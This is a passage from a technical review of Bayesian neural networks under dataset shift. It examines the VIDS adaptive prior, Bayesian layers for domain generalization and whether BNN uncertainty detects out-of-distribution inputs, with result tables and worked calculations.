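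Both simulations violate the proposition's condition. Half of the test inputs in the regression task and about a quarter in the classification task lie where the training set has no data, so VIDS's success there can't come from an environment that resembled the true shift.

### Photographs, faces and tabular data

The tests on real data used small training sets and ten repetitions:

- **CIFAR-10:** The training set had 5,000 photographs, 90% clean and 10% corrupted. The test set reversed these proportions. The corruptions were defocus blur, glass blur and reduced contrast, each in a separate experiment.
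- **CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits:** The training set had 500 images, 90% of them with a certain attribute, and the test set again reversed the proportions. The networks predicted blond hair when the share of people with pale skin or grey hair changed, and sex when the share with heavy makeup changed.
- **Boston, Concrete and Wine:** The researchers split each regression dataset into two clusters. The more spread-out cluster supplied 90% of the training data, and the other supplied 90% of the test data.

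VIDS had the highest accuracy in all six image experiments and the lowest average RMSE on all three regression datasets. The tuning was reasonably fair. For the image experiments, Slavutsky and Blei chose every method's settings on a different shift from those tested (pixelated photographs for CIFAR-10 and blurry portraits for CelebA).

We can learn little about uncertainty from these results, though. In the June 2025 version of the paper, the real-data figures show accuracy and RMSE, and the only calibration error in the appendix is for the simulated classification. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that most studies that measure calibration under shift use only artificial corruptions, so calibration results for the portraits would have been especially useful.

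The tests also don't involve truly unfamiliar inputs, because the training sets contained 500 labelled corrupted photographs, or 50 labelled portraits without the attribute. The main difficulty was learning from inputs of a kind that made up a small minority of the training data but the majority of the test data. This suits VIDS, because the proposition's condition plausibly holds and the variance penalty discourages uneven performance. The problem is common, but it differs from the one the adaptive prior was meant to solve. In the portraits, the shares of the classes probably changed too. People with grey hair are rarely blond, so a training set in which 90% have grey hair would contain few blond people.

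The comparison also lacked a deep ensemble and an ordinary BNN with a fixed prior. Comparing against the ordinary BNN would have been the most direct test of whether conditioning on the new input helps. The included baselines are not especially strong, since Postels and colleagues had found that methods of this kind were poorly calibrated under shift.

### From adult hearts to children's

In *VIDS-Seg*, Fischer and Özkan Elsen (2026) added the missing comparison with an ensemble. They adapted VIDS to segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image, trained it to outline the left ventricle in ultrasound scans of adult hearts, and tested it on 5,796 images from children. As in the original VIDS, only the last layer has a distribution over its weights. The baselines were an ensemble of ten networks and PHiSeg, a model designed to represent disagreement between the people who draw the outlines.

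All three methods accurately outlined the hearts of children aged one and over, with an average overlap score above 0.90 out of 1. For infants, the score fell to about 0.84 or 0.85 with every method. Fischer and Özkan Elsen therefore treated infants as the out-of-distribution group.

They measured the correlation between each image's uncertainty map and its error map, where 1 is a perfect match. They repeated this after temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's overall confidence with a single number, here fitted on data from adults.

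| Method | Older children | Infants | Older children, scaled | Infants, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIDS-Seg | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| PHiSeg | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

VIDS-Seg was clearly better than the ensemble at showing where in an image its errors were, and temperature scaling removed only part of the difference. This is the best evidence so far that VIDS produces useful uncertainty estimates on real data.

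The result is weaker evidence for the adaptive prior. The advantage was slightly smaller for infants than for older children (0.13 compared with 0.15, and 0.08 compared with 0.11 after scaling), but it should have been larger if the prior helped by recognising unfamiliar inputs. The extra training of the last layer may have improved the uncertainty maps in general, which could be tested by giving the same network an ordinary Bayesian last layer. The correlation also compares pixels within one image, so it doesn't measure whether VIDS-Seg was less certain about infants overall, which a doctor would need as a warning.

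It isn't clear that the prior in VIDS-Seg still penalises confidence. Its published energy function averages a log-probability over pixels but omits the sum over both labels. The omission may be a notational slip, but Fischer and Özkan Elsen describe the quantity as the log-probability "under the predictive distribution". If that means weighting each label's log-probability by the network's own predicted probability, an input contributes −0.69 at even odds and −0.09 at a logit of 4, so the prior would reward confidence.

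They also used the outlines to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat. VIDS-Seg had the lowest average error for infants. Its estimates separated infants with a fraction below 50% from the others with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the ensemble and 0.81 for PHiSeg. These figures measure the accuracy of the estimates, not how well the network detected its own errors.

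### Can each question have its own posterior?

In VIDS, an unlabeled test input provides information about the weights, so the prediction for one input can depend on which other test inputs the model is given. An unlabeled input shouldn't provide any such information if the weights describe a fixed relation between inputs and labels.

In the one-weight model with the full-strength prior, VIDS predicts 0.95 at $x = 1$. Conditioning the prior on $x = 5$ as well lowers that prediction to 0.43. With a thousand unlabelled inputs at $x = 5$, the model would predict almost exactly zero there with an epistemic variance of only 0.001, so it would be nearly certain about a region where it had seen no labels. The algorithm avoids this by handling new inputs one at a time, but Slavutsky and Blei intend the prior to adjust more as more test inputs arrive.

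VIDS is more coherent than the distance-aware prior in one respect. When the label of a new input arrives, the input joins the training set, but its term in the energy stays the same. Bayes' rule therefore gives the same exact posterior as if the example had been in the training set from the start. If one fixed the list of inputs of interest in advance and always included all of them, VIDS would be an ordinary Bayesian model with an unusual prior. Changing the list breaks this consistency, as do shrinking the KL penalty and replacing the exact posterior with a network's output.

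Methods that use unlabelled inputs to inform the weights can push them in opposite directions. *Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift*, like VIDS, lets these inputs inform the posterior, but it extends entropy minimisation, which favours weights that make confident predictions on the new inputs. That makes sense if each new input clearly belongs to one class. VIDS instead favours even odds on the same inputs, which makes sense if the learned relation may no longer hold. We can't tell from the inputs alone which assumption is right.

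Separate posteriors also make it hard to combine predictions. A BNN with a single posterior can use the same sampled weights for two inputs, so it can represent errors that they share. The ejection fraction, for example, is calculated from the ventricle's volume when it is full and when it has contracted. If the true volumes are 100 and 50, the fraction is 50%, and it stays at 50% if a network overestimates both volumes by 10%. If the network instead underestimates the second by 10%, the fraction rises to 59%. Each member of the ensemble outlined both images, so shared errors could cancel. VIDS-Seg has a different posterior for each image, so Fischer and Özkan Elsen had to pair its samples at random.

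## Bayesian layers for domain generalization

VIDS had to imitate shifts by resampling one training set, but in domain generalization a network can learn from real differences between its training domains. In *A Bit More Bayesian*, Xiao, Shen and colleagues (2021) put distributions over the weights of a network's last two layers and penalised the network for treating the same kind of object differently in different domains. This raised accuracy on unseen domains in four benchmarks, but they didn't measure calibration, and the choice of prior seems to explain only a small part of the gain.

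### Three domains for training, one for testing

The main benchmark, PACS, has 9,991 pictures of seven kinds of object in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. To test a method on sketches, researchers train a network on labelled pictures from the other three domains and use no sketches until the test. They repeat this for each domain and usually report the average of the four accuracies.

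Xiao and colleagues also imitate this test during training. At each step they choose one training domain, such as cartoons, to stand in for the unseen one, and compare its images with photographs and paintings of the same class.

### Random weights in the last two layers

The model starts from a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier already trained on a large collection of photographs. Only the last two layers are Bayesian. Each of their weights has its own normal distribution, fitted by mean-field variational inference. The first of these two layers, with weights $\phi$, computes a list of features $z$, and the second, with weights $\psi$, turns the features into class probabilities. The network's input layer keeps ordinary weights, so the model avoids the random weights on dead pixels that made HMC fragile.

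The prior on each random weight is an equal mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian:

$$p(w) = \tfrac12\,N(0,\,0.1^2) + \tfrac12\,N(0,\,1.5^2)$$

Its variance is 1.13, close to that of a standard Gaussian, but it puts more probability near zero and in the tails. A weight falls within 0.1 of zero with probability 0.37 (0.08 under the standard Gaussian) and beyond ±4 with probability 0.004 (0.00006 under the standard Gaussian). It therefore resembles the heavy-tailed priors from earlier sections, and it contains no information about domains.

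### What counts as invariant

Suppose that $g_\zeta$ moves an image into another domain, for example by rotating a digit by an angle $\zeta$. Xiao and colleagues call a network domain-invariant if its prediction never changes under such a move:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid g_\zeta(x)) \quad \text{for every } \zeta$$

No formula turns a cartoon dog into a photograph of the same dog, so the method compares the cartoon with photographs and paintings of other dogs. It computes the KL divergence between the prediction for the cartoon and the prediction for each of these images, then averages the divergences.

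This is stricter than comparing the cartoon with the average of the other predictions. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 for the cartoon, 0.5 for a photograph and 0.9 for a painting. The average of the last two is also 0.7, so the divergence from the average would be zero. The divergences between the cartoon's prediction and each of the other two average 0.12.

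The same requirement applies to the features. Because the weights in $\phi$ are normal, each feature is normal too. If a feature has variance $\delta^2$ for both images and means $\gamma_t$ and $\gamma_s$, the divergence is

$$\frac{(\gamma_t - \gamma_s)^2}{2\delta^2}$$

If two means are 1 apart, the penalty is 0.5 when the variance is 1 and 0.125 when it is 4. The network can therefore reduce the penalty either by making the features more alike or by making the weights more random.

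### The training objective

Let $x_t$ be an image from the stand-in domain with label $y_t$, and let $x_s$ be a comparison image. Training minimises the following sum, averaged over comparison images and random draws of the weights:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\underbrace{-\log p(y_t \mid x_t, \phi, \psi)}_{\text{fit to the label}} \\
&+ \underbrace{\lambda_\psi\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(y \mid z_t, \psi)\,\big\|\,p(y \mid z_s, \psi)\big]}_{\text{same predictions across domains}}
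+ \underbrace{\lambda_\phi\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z \mid x_t, \phi)\,\big\|\,p(z \mid x_s, \phi)\big]}_{\text{same features across domains}} \\
&+ \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big[q(\psi)\,\big\|\,p(\psi)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(\phi)\,\big\|\,p(\phi)\big]}_{\text{prior}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The first and last lines are ordinary variational inference, and the prior appears only in the last. The middle line adds the invariance requirement.

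Xiao and colleagues set $\lambda_\psi$ to 100, which makes the requirement on predictions very strong. In the dog example, the divergence of 0.12 adds about 12 to the objective, while the label adds only 0.36. The main text gives $\lambda_\phi$ as 0.1, but the appendix gives it as 1.

### Accuracy on the four benchmarks

Office-Home has about 15,500 pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object, also in four domains. The other two benchmarks are rotated versions of MNIST and FashionMNIST, with training images turned by 15 to 75 degrees and test images by 0 or 90 degrees. The third column gives the best earlier method in the paper's comparison.

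| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Best earlier method | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.3% | 85.2% | 85.5% |
| Office-Home | 62.6% | 65.6% | 66.4% |
| Rotated MNIST, unseen angles | 93.5% | 94.7% | 96.5% |
| Rotated FashionMNIST, unseen angles | 76.9% | 78.0% | 83.5% |

The lead over the best earlier method is small on PACS and Office-Home and larger on the rotated images. On the rotated images, the method improved accuracy at both familiar and unseen angles, but more at unseen angles, where the data are shifted. Accuracy on FashionMNIST rose by 6.6 points at unseen angles and 1.9 points at familiar ones. On MNIST the gains were 3.0 and 0.6 points.

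All these results measure accuracy. The only evidence on uncertainty is a set of misclassified images, each shown with the network's two highest class probabilities. Xiao and colleagues point out that the correct class still gets a high probability for these images. That is encouraging, but a few selected errors can't show whether the network is well calibrated.

Good accuracy on a new domain doesn't guarantee good calibration there. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a digit classifier calibrated on its training domains had a calibration error of 1.5% on those domains and 16.2% on a new one. The invariance requirement might make calibration on new domains worse, because it trains the network to be equally confident in every domain. Equal confidence is useful if the network can recognise a dog in any style, but it removes a drop in confidence that could indicate an unfamiliar style.

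Measuring calibration on unseen domains isn't difficult. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) measured it, along with accuracy and NLL, for 540 training runs with five non-Bayesian methods.

### Weight uncertainty or invariance?

Xiao and colleagues added random weights and the invariance requirement separately on PACS. The table gives average accuracy over the four test domains.

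| Layers changed | Neither | Random weights only | Invariance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 80.28% | 81.93% | 82.46% | 84.11% |
| Second-to-last layer | 80.28% | 82.02% | 82.94% | 83.71% |
| Both layers | 80.28% | 83.54% | 83.39% | 85.45% |

With both layers changed, random weights alone added 3.3 points and invariance alone added 3.1, so they contributed about equally. Together they added 5.2 points, less than the 6.4-point sum of their separate gains. The combined gain equals the sum in the last-layer row and falls short of it in the other rows, so these results don't support Xiao and colleagues' description of the combination as synergistic.

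The increase from 83.39% to 85.45% also may not be due to the random weights alone, because the invariance requirement changes too. It compares single values when the weights are ordinary and distributions when they are random. Using random weights also introduces three changes at once: noise during training, a prior, and an average over several draws. An ensemble or dropout baseline would have helped to separate their effects.

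Adding weight uncertainty to a third layer, without extending the invariance requirement to it, raised accuracy only from 85.45% to 85.51%.

One experiment does isolate the prior's effect by replacing the mixture with a standard Gaussian. This lowered accuracy on all four test domains, including a drop from 83.9% to 82.0% on paintings. Dropping the invariance requirement lowered accuracy on paintings by a similar amount, to 82.1%. So the prior's shape matters, although even with the Gaussian, the method was far more accurate on paintings than ordinary training, which reached 75.1%.

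This comparison favours the mixture somewhat. Xiao and colleagues chose the mixture's 50:50 split because it gave the best accuracy on cartoons when cartoons were the unseen domain, which amounts to tuning on test data for that domain. They tried only one variance for the Gaussian, and a tuned Gaussian might have done as well as the mixture.

### How strong is ordinary training?

Many specialised methods for domain generalization had looked successful before *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared them under equal conditions. Its test suite, DomainBed, gives every method the same type of network, the same data augmentation and an equally thorough search for good settings. The baseline pools the images from all the training domains and trains as usual. The comparison involved training 45,900 networks.

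In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy over seven datasets, and the best of eight specialised methods averaged 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average under any of the three rules they tried for choosing settings. Choosing settings on the test domain raised ordinary training's accuracy on PACS from 85.7% to 87.1%, so a method tuned that way can look better than it is. *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) still tuned its method on test-domain accuracy.

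The tuned baseline reached 85.7% on PACS and 67.5% on Office-Home, both slightly higher than the results of Xiao and colleagues. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ResNet-50, a larger network than Xiao and colleagues used, so this doesn't show that the Bayesian layers are useless.

*Bayesian Domain Invariant Learning via Posterior Generalization of Parameter Distributions* (Shen, Pan and colleagues, 2023) provides a fairer comparison because it ran DomainBed with ResNet-18. It tested ordinary training, a plain BNN, and its own method, PTG, which fits a separate posterior for each training domain and then merges them. For each weight, the merged mean is the average of the domain means, and the merged variance is the average domain variance plus the variance of the means. If a weight has mean 1 and variance 0.01 in all three domains, its merged variance stays at 0.01. If the means are instead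 −1, 0 and 1, the merged variance is 0.68, so the weight becomes very uncertain.

PTG-Lite is a non-Bayesian version that averages weights across domains and removes those that vary too much. VLCS combines four older photo collections, and Terra Incognita contains pictures of wild animals from four locations.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
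| Ordinary training | 79.8% | 75.7% | 58.9% | 41.7% | 64.0% |
| Plain BNN | 81.3% | 74.0% | 59.2% | 40.9% | 63.9% |
| PTG-Lite | 83.0% | 75.9% | 60.9% | 44.9% | 66.2% |
| PTG | 83.7% | 76.1% | 61.6% | 44.7% | 66.5% |

Random weights alone gave no benefit on average. The only clear gain was on PACS, and it came entirely from sketches, where accuracy rose from 71.4% to 78.6%. Xiao and colleagues ran their ablation only on PACS, so the 3.3-point gain they found from random weights may not carry over to other datasets.

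PTG improved on ordinary training, but PTG-Lite achieved most of that gain without a distribution over the weights. With ResNet-50, PTG-Lite scored slightly higher than PTG (71.5% compared with 71.0%), although Shen and colleagues had weakened PTG there to save memory. The benefit seems to come mainly from combining what the network learned in different domains.

Ordinary training with ResNet-18 scored about 80% on PACS in both studies, so the 85.5% that Xiao and colleagues reported is still a substantial improvement for a network of that size. But Shen and colleagues didn't include that method, and its advantage may shrink under DomainBed's rules. On PACS photographs, Xiao and colleagues reported 92.9% for their baseline and 96.0% for their full method. Ordinary training of a ResNet-18 reached 95.1% on photographs in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), so better ordinary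 training could provide most of that gain.

The baseline has also improved since 2020. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites the finding from *ERM++* (2023) that further tuning put ordinary training ahead of all recent methods on DomainBed. The 2025 paper also proves that pooling the domains is suboptimal when the relation between input and label differs between them. This is unlikely to matter on PACS, where a picture of a dog is labelled "dog" in every style.

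Some newer methods beat ordinary training. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), Fishr, which makes the training gradients similar across domains, scored 85.5% on PACS, compared with 83.8% for ordinary training. Three older methods that encourage invariance scored between 81.1% and 83.5%. Requiring invariance can therefore help, depending on what has to stay the same.

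### Bayesian methods from 2025 and 2026

The best recent evidence for weight uncertainty comes from speech. In *Bayesian Learning for Domain-Invariant Speaker Verification and Anti-Spoofing*, Li, Mak and colleagues (2025) trained networks to check whether a voice belongs to a given person. Their network normalises each recording in two ways and combines the results using learned weights for each frequency. They compared single values for these weights with a Bayesian version with a standard Gaussian prior. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts impostors at the same rate as it rejects genuine speakers.

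| Network | FFSVC (seen) | CN-Celeb (seen) | HI-MIA (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the frequency weights | 4.56% | 16.01% | 12.65% |
| Ordinary frequency weights | 4.26% | 16.08% | 14.16% |
| Bayesian frequency weights | 4.24% | 16.96% | 8.15% |

The Bayesian version greatly reduced the error on the unseen dataset but made little difference or did slightly worse on the seen ones. Ordinary frequency weights increased the unseen error, which fits the explanation that they had overfitted to the few training domains. The gain comes from a single unseen dataset, and the comparison covers error rates rather than calibration.

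*DeepBayesFlow* (Fang, 2026) reports better generalization to unseen patients and imaging conditions in prostate MRI segmentation. It places distributions over latent variables computed from each image, not over the network's weights, so the result doesn't test a weight prior.

### Prior or training objective?

Overall, the evidence suggests that most of the improvement comes from the training procedure. The mixture prior improved accuracy on PACS, but neither it nor the standard Gaussian contains information about how domains differ. Xiao and colleagues' network learns that from the invariance requirement, which can't be part of a prior because it uses the labels to decide which images to compare. Li and colleagues obtained their large gain with the standard Gaussian, so they didn't need an unusual prior either. *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025) drops the explicit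 prior altogether and relies on the optimiser's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others.

A prior could contain this kind of information. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Framework for Multisource Domain Adaptation* (2025), each training domain has its own weights, and a prior pulls them all towards a shared set. This prior directly encodes how similar the domains should be, because the strength of the pull determines whether their networks are nearly identical or nearly separate. However, the method is designed for domain adaptation, where unlabelled examples from the new domain are available during training.

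## Do Bayesian networks recognise unfamiliar inputs? Tests of the assumption

D'Angelo and Henning tested whether networks sampled from a BNN's posterior disagree about unfamiliar inputs. They used exact inference, so a poor approximation could not have caused any failure. They found that the function prior determines where the sampled networks disagree, and that common architectures don't reliably produce disagreement where data are missing. In later image tests, BNNs detected unfamiliar images better than ordinary networks when the training sets were small, but in a large benchmark from 2026 a BNN with a Gaussian prior was no better than an ordinary network.

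### Two data points and three kernels

An infinitely wide BNN is a Gaussian process, and for regression with Gaussian noise its epistemic variance at a new input $x^*$ has an exact formula:

$$\sigma^2(x^*) = k(x^*,x^*) - k(x^*,X)\,[K + s^2 I]^{-1}\,k(X,x^*)$$

The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to the training inputs $X$. $K$ contains the kernel values between training inputs, and $s^2$ is the noise variance. The labels don't appear, so once the kernel is fixed, only the positions of the inputs matter.

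Suppose there are two noiseless training points, at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$. The linear kernel $k(x,x') = 1 + xx'$ is a prior over straight lines whose intercept and slope are independent $N(0,1)$ variables. At $x = 0$, where there is no data, it gives a posterior variance of $1 - (1^2 + 1^2)/2 = 0$. The posterior variance is zero everywhere else too, because two points determine a line. The squared-exponential kernel $k(x,x') = \exp(-(x-x')^2/2)$ assumes only that nearby inputs have similar outputs. The last column of the table uses the kernel of an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs) and D'Angelo and Henning's usual prior variances. Each cell gives the posterior variance, with the prior variance in brackets.

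| Input | Linear | Squared-exponential | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (1) | 0.35 (1) | 0.08 (1.5) |
| 1, as in training | 0 (2) | 0 (1) | 0 (2) |
| 2 | 0 (5) | 0.63 (1) | 0.24 (3.5) |
| 5 | 0 (26) | 1.00 (1) | 4.07 (14) |

With the squared-exponential kernel, the variance is positive between the two points and has returned to its prior level by $x = 5$. The ReLU network also becomes uncertain far from the points, but it keeps only 5% of its prior variance in the gap between them.

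With noise, the variance in the linear case becomes $(1+x^2)\,s^2/(2+s^2)$, which is lowest at $x = 0$ and twice as high at the training points. A detector that ranked inputs by variance would therefore rate $x = 0$, which is not in the training data, as more familiar than the training points.

D'Angelo and Henning argue that the squared-exponential kernel works better because its prior variance is the same everywhere and the second term in the formula behaves much like a density estimate, since a training point reduces the variance only if it is close to $x^*$. Low variance therefore means that training inputs are nearby. By contrast, the ReLU kernel's prior variance grows with the size of the input, and its values don't fall steadily with distance.

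### From infinite networks to finite ones

To see whether this matters in practice, D'Angelo and Henning drew 20 training points from two clusters in a plane and compared networks with different activation functions. All of them fitted the data, but the infinitely wide ReLU network's uncertainty didn't follow the clusters. With a cosine activation, the uncertainty looked almost the same as with the squared-exponential kernel. In a radial basis function network, where each hidden unit responds only to a small region, the uncertainty was sensible near the data but fell far from the origin, where few units respond.

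They then used HMC to sample finite networks of the same three kinds, and the uncertainty closely resembled that of the infinite versions even at moderate widths. A second dataset had 50 points on two concentric rings. Only the squared-exponential kernel and the radial basis function network gave enough uncertainty in the empty centre and between the rings to detect outliers there, while ReLU networks failed to detect them in either region.

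The scale of the weight prior also mattered. In a one-dimensional example, D'Angelo and Henning gave the same network either a fixed weight variance or a variance divided by the layer's width. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from it differed greatly.

These problems are small, chosen so that inference is exact or nearly exact and the uncertainty can be plotted. For images, D'Angelo and Henning split MNIST into five tasks with two digits each, such as telling 0 from 1, and treated each as regression with labels −1 and 1. They used exact Gaussian processes with 1,000 training images per task. The unfamiliar images were the other eight digits or clothing images from FashionMNIST.

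| Kernel | Accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential, length-scale 1 | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Squared-exponential, length-scale 5 | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Squared-exponential, length-scale 10 | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU network, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

On 784-pixel images, the squared-exponential kernel lost its advantage at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The ReLU network was about as good on other digits and slightly better on clothes, so the two-dimensional plots don't predict performance on images. D'Angelo and Henning attribute this to pixel-by-pixel distance being a poor measure of similarity. Some foreign images lie closer to the training set than some test digits do, so a short length-scale makes the model uncertain about real digits and a long one makes it confident about foreign images.

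They also searched two-dimensional slices of the image space for the points where the ReLU network was least uncertain, and the images at those points barely looked like digits. This result is more worrying than the AUROC figures, because a benchmark covers only the unfamiliar images that someone thought to include.

A BNN can still recognise unfamiliar inputs. The near-exact HMC network from the earlier sections detected foreign images slightly better than an ensemble did. But a good detection score is not evidence that a method approximates the posterior well, because the exact posterior may be a poor detector.

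### Does a better prior make a worse detector?

D'Angelo and Henning suspect that generalization and OOD detection conflict, as mentioned in the first section. In their example, they fit two Gaussian processes to 35 noisy points from a sine wave. One has a squared-exponential kernel, and the other has a periodic kernel, which encodes the correct belief that the function repeats. On held-out data from the same range, the mean squared error was 0.014 with the periodic kernel and 0.029 with the squared-exponential kernel. The results varied a lot between runs, but the log marginal likelihood, a standard score for comparing priors, was also better with the periodic kernel (−23.5 compared with −27.6). However, the periodic kernel's uncertainty stayed low far outside the training range, so it was useless for telling whether an input was familiar.

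They connect this to a bound on the expected error from PAC-Bayes theory. For a given training set, the bound is tightest when the following quantity is smallest:

$$N\beta\,R(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $R(q)$ is the average training error of functions drawn from the posterior $q$, $p$ is the prior and $\beta$ is a constant. The KL term favours a prior that needs little revision, such as one containing only functions of the right kind, whereas detecting unfamiliar inputs requires functions that disagree away from the training data.

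The conflict is real but limited. If the sine wave continues, the periodic model's confidence far from the training data is justified, even though the input is unfamiliar.

A prior can also limit a pattern to inputs near the data. Multiplying the periodic kernel by a squared-exponential one with a length-scale of 20 leaves a correlation of 0.95 between points one period apart, but only about 0.01 between points 60 units apart. The model could then use the repetition within the training range and still become uncertain far outside it, though it would give up accurate predictions there.

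Choosing such a kernel is easy when there is a single input variable, but hard when the inputs are photographs. D'Angelo and Henning point out that methods for building a weight prior to imitate a chosen Gaussian process match it only within a region set in advance. As with context points, someone has to decide beforehand where the unfamiliar inputs might be.

### Small training sets

BNNs should help most when data are scarce. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) tested this with at most 5,000 training images. They used mean-field variational inference and drew 500 networks from each approximate posterior.

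On MNIST they trained a small convolutional network from scratch, with a mixture of two Gaussians as the prior on each weight:

$$p(w) = 0.75\,N(0,\,0.1^2) + 0.25\,N(0,\,0.5^2)$$

The CIFAR-10 experiment used a ResNet-18 with an independent Gaussian prior on each weight, based on the weights of a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. The baselines were ordinary networks, one trained from scratch on MNIST and the other fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

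The table compares several scores by their mean AUROC over four sets of foreign images. Entropy measures how spread out the class probabilities are. The largest logit is the highest class score before the network converts its scores to probabilities. The two distance scores compare an image's logits with those of its nearest training images, and the second also reflects how clearly the image belongs to one class. For the BNN, Raina and Schmah computed each score from the averaged probabilities or averaged logits.

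| Score | MNIST, 1,000 images: ordinary | MNIST: BNN | CIFAR-10, 5,000 images: ordinary | CIFAR-10: BNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.905 | 0.912 |
| Largest logit | 0.504 | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.926 |
| Distance | 0.854 | 0.865 | 0.818 | 0.813 |
| Distance with classes | 0.870 | 0.938 | 0.903 | 0.909 |
| Mutual information | – | 0.904 | – | 0.687 |

The Bayesian version won seven of the eight direct comparisons, by large margins on MNIST and small ones on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, its average lead in entropy over the foreign sets shrank from 0.39 with 500 training images to 0.16 with 5,000. This would be expected if the prior matters most when data are scarce.

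It's less clear that uncertainty about the weights caused the gain. The ordinary MNIST network had no prior, so nothing discouraged large weights, and with 1,000 images it classified 88.3% of digits correctly, compared with 95.2% for the BNN. The study didn't compare the BNN with a MAP network, which uses a prior but doesn't average predictions, or with a deep ensemble, which averages predictions without variational inference. On CIFAR-10, where both networks started from good weights, the difference nearly vanished.

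Mutual information measures disagreement between networks most directly. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two networks give a class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the mutual information is 0.37. If both give 0.5, it is zero, because the predictions agree even though each is uncertain. Mutual information performed far worse than plain entropy on CIFAR-10, and scored only 0.564 on photographs of textures, close to guessing.

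Raina and Schmah blame the simple Gaussian prior and suggest that the richer mixture explains why mutual information worked on MNIST. But the mixture's shape had no effect on training. The KL divergence from a mixture has no exact formula, so they replaced it with an upper bound, the weighted average of the KL divergences from the two components. For a normal $q$, this bound simplifies to

$$\sum_i \pi_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q\,\big\|\,N(0,\sigma_i^2)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big[q\,\big\|\,N(0,\bar\sigma^2)\big] + \text{const}, \qquad \frac{1}{\bar\sigma^2} = \sum_i\frac{\pi_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

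where $\pi_i$ are the weights of the mixture. With their settings, $1/\bar\sigma^2$ is $75 + 1 = 76$, so $\bar\sigma$ is 0.115. The constant doesn't depend on $q$, so training was the same as with a single Gaussian of standard deviation 0.115. They also multiplied the penalty by 0.1, which weakened the prior further. Both experiments therefore tested Gaussian priors, and the difference in mutual information must come from something else, such as the dataset, the network or the pretraining.

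### A Gaussian BNN in a large benchmark

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 methods using a common software package. Their BNN again used mean-field variational inference, with 100 sampled networks. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the prior on each weight was a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was a Gaussian centred on the pretrained weight, with standard deviation 0.05.

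The table gives AUROC. "Near" images resemble the training data but show other classes, and "far" images, such as textures, are less similar. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the weights of a trained network.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| BNN, Gaussian prior | 0.828 | 0.835 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
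| Laplace approximation | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Ensemble of ten, credal | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Ten BNNs, credal | 0.872 | 0.898 | 0.800 | 0.823 |

The BNN was clearly worse than an ordinary network at recognising unfamiliar inputs on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it was worse on near images and equal on far ones. On a related ImageNet task, declining to answer when a prediction is likely to be wrong, the BNN scored 0.930, slightly above the ordinary network's 0.927 but below the ensemble's 0.935.

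The BNN may have done poorly partly because of the score used to rank the images. Hofman and colleagues used epistemic uncertainty, which for the BNN is the same mutual information that failed for Raina and Schmah on CIFAR-10. Mutual information measures disagreement among a model's predictions for the same image. An ordinary network makes only one prediction per image, so its score measures something else. But the ensemble did well with mutual information, so the score can't be the whole explanation.

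The two credal rows show how much the score can matter. A credal method treats the members' predictions as a set of plausible answers instead of averaging them, and measures uncertainty by the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in the set. The credal ensemble used the same ten networks as the ordinary ensemble, yet its AUROC was 0.008 to 0.024 higher in all four columns. In another test, Hofman and colleagues replaced the BNN's entropy-based score with one based on the most likely class, and its AUROC on CIFAR-100 images fell from 0.828 to 0.682. Differences between priors would have to be larger than these effects to stand out across studies that use different scores.

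The ten BNNs in the last row had zero-mean Gaussian priors with standard deviations from 0.1 to 3.0 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.01 to 0.15 on ImageNet. Together they did much better than the single BNN. But the comparison changes the priors, the number of separately trained networks and the score at once, so it doesn't show which standard deviation was best or whether varying it helped.

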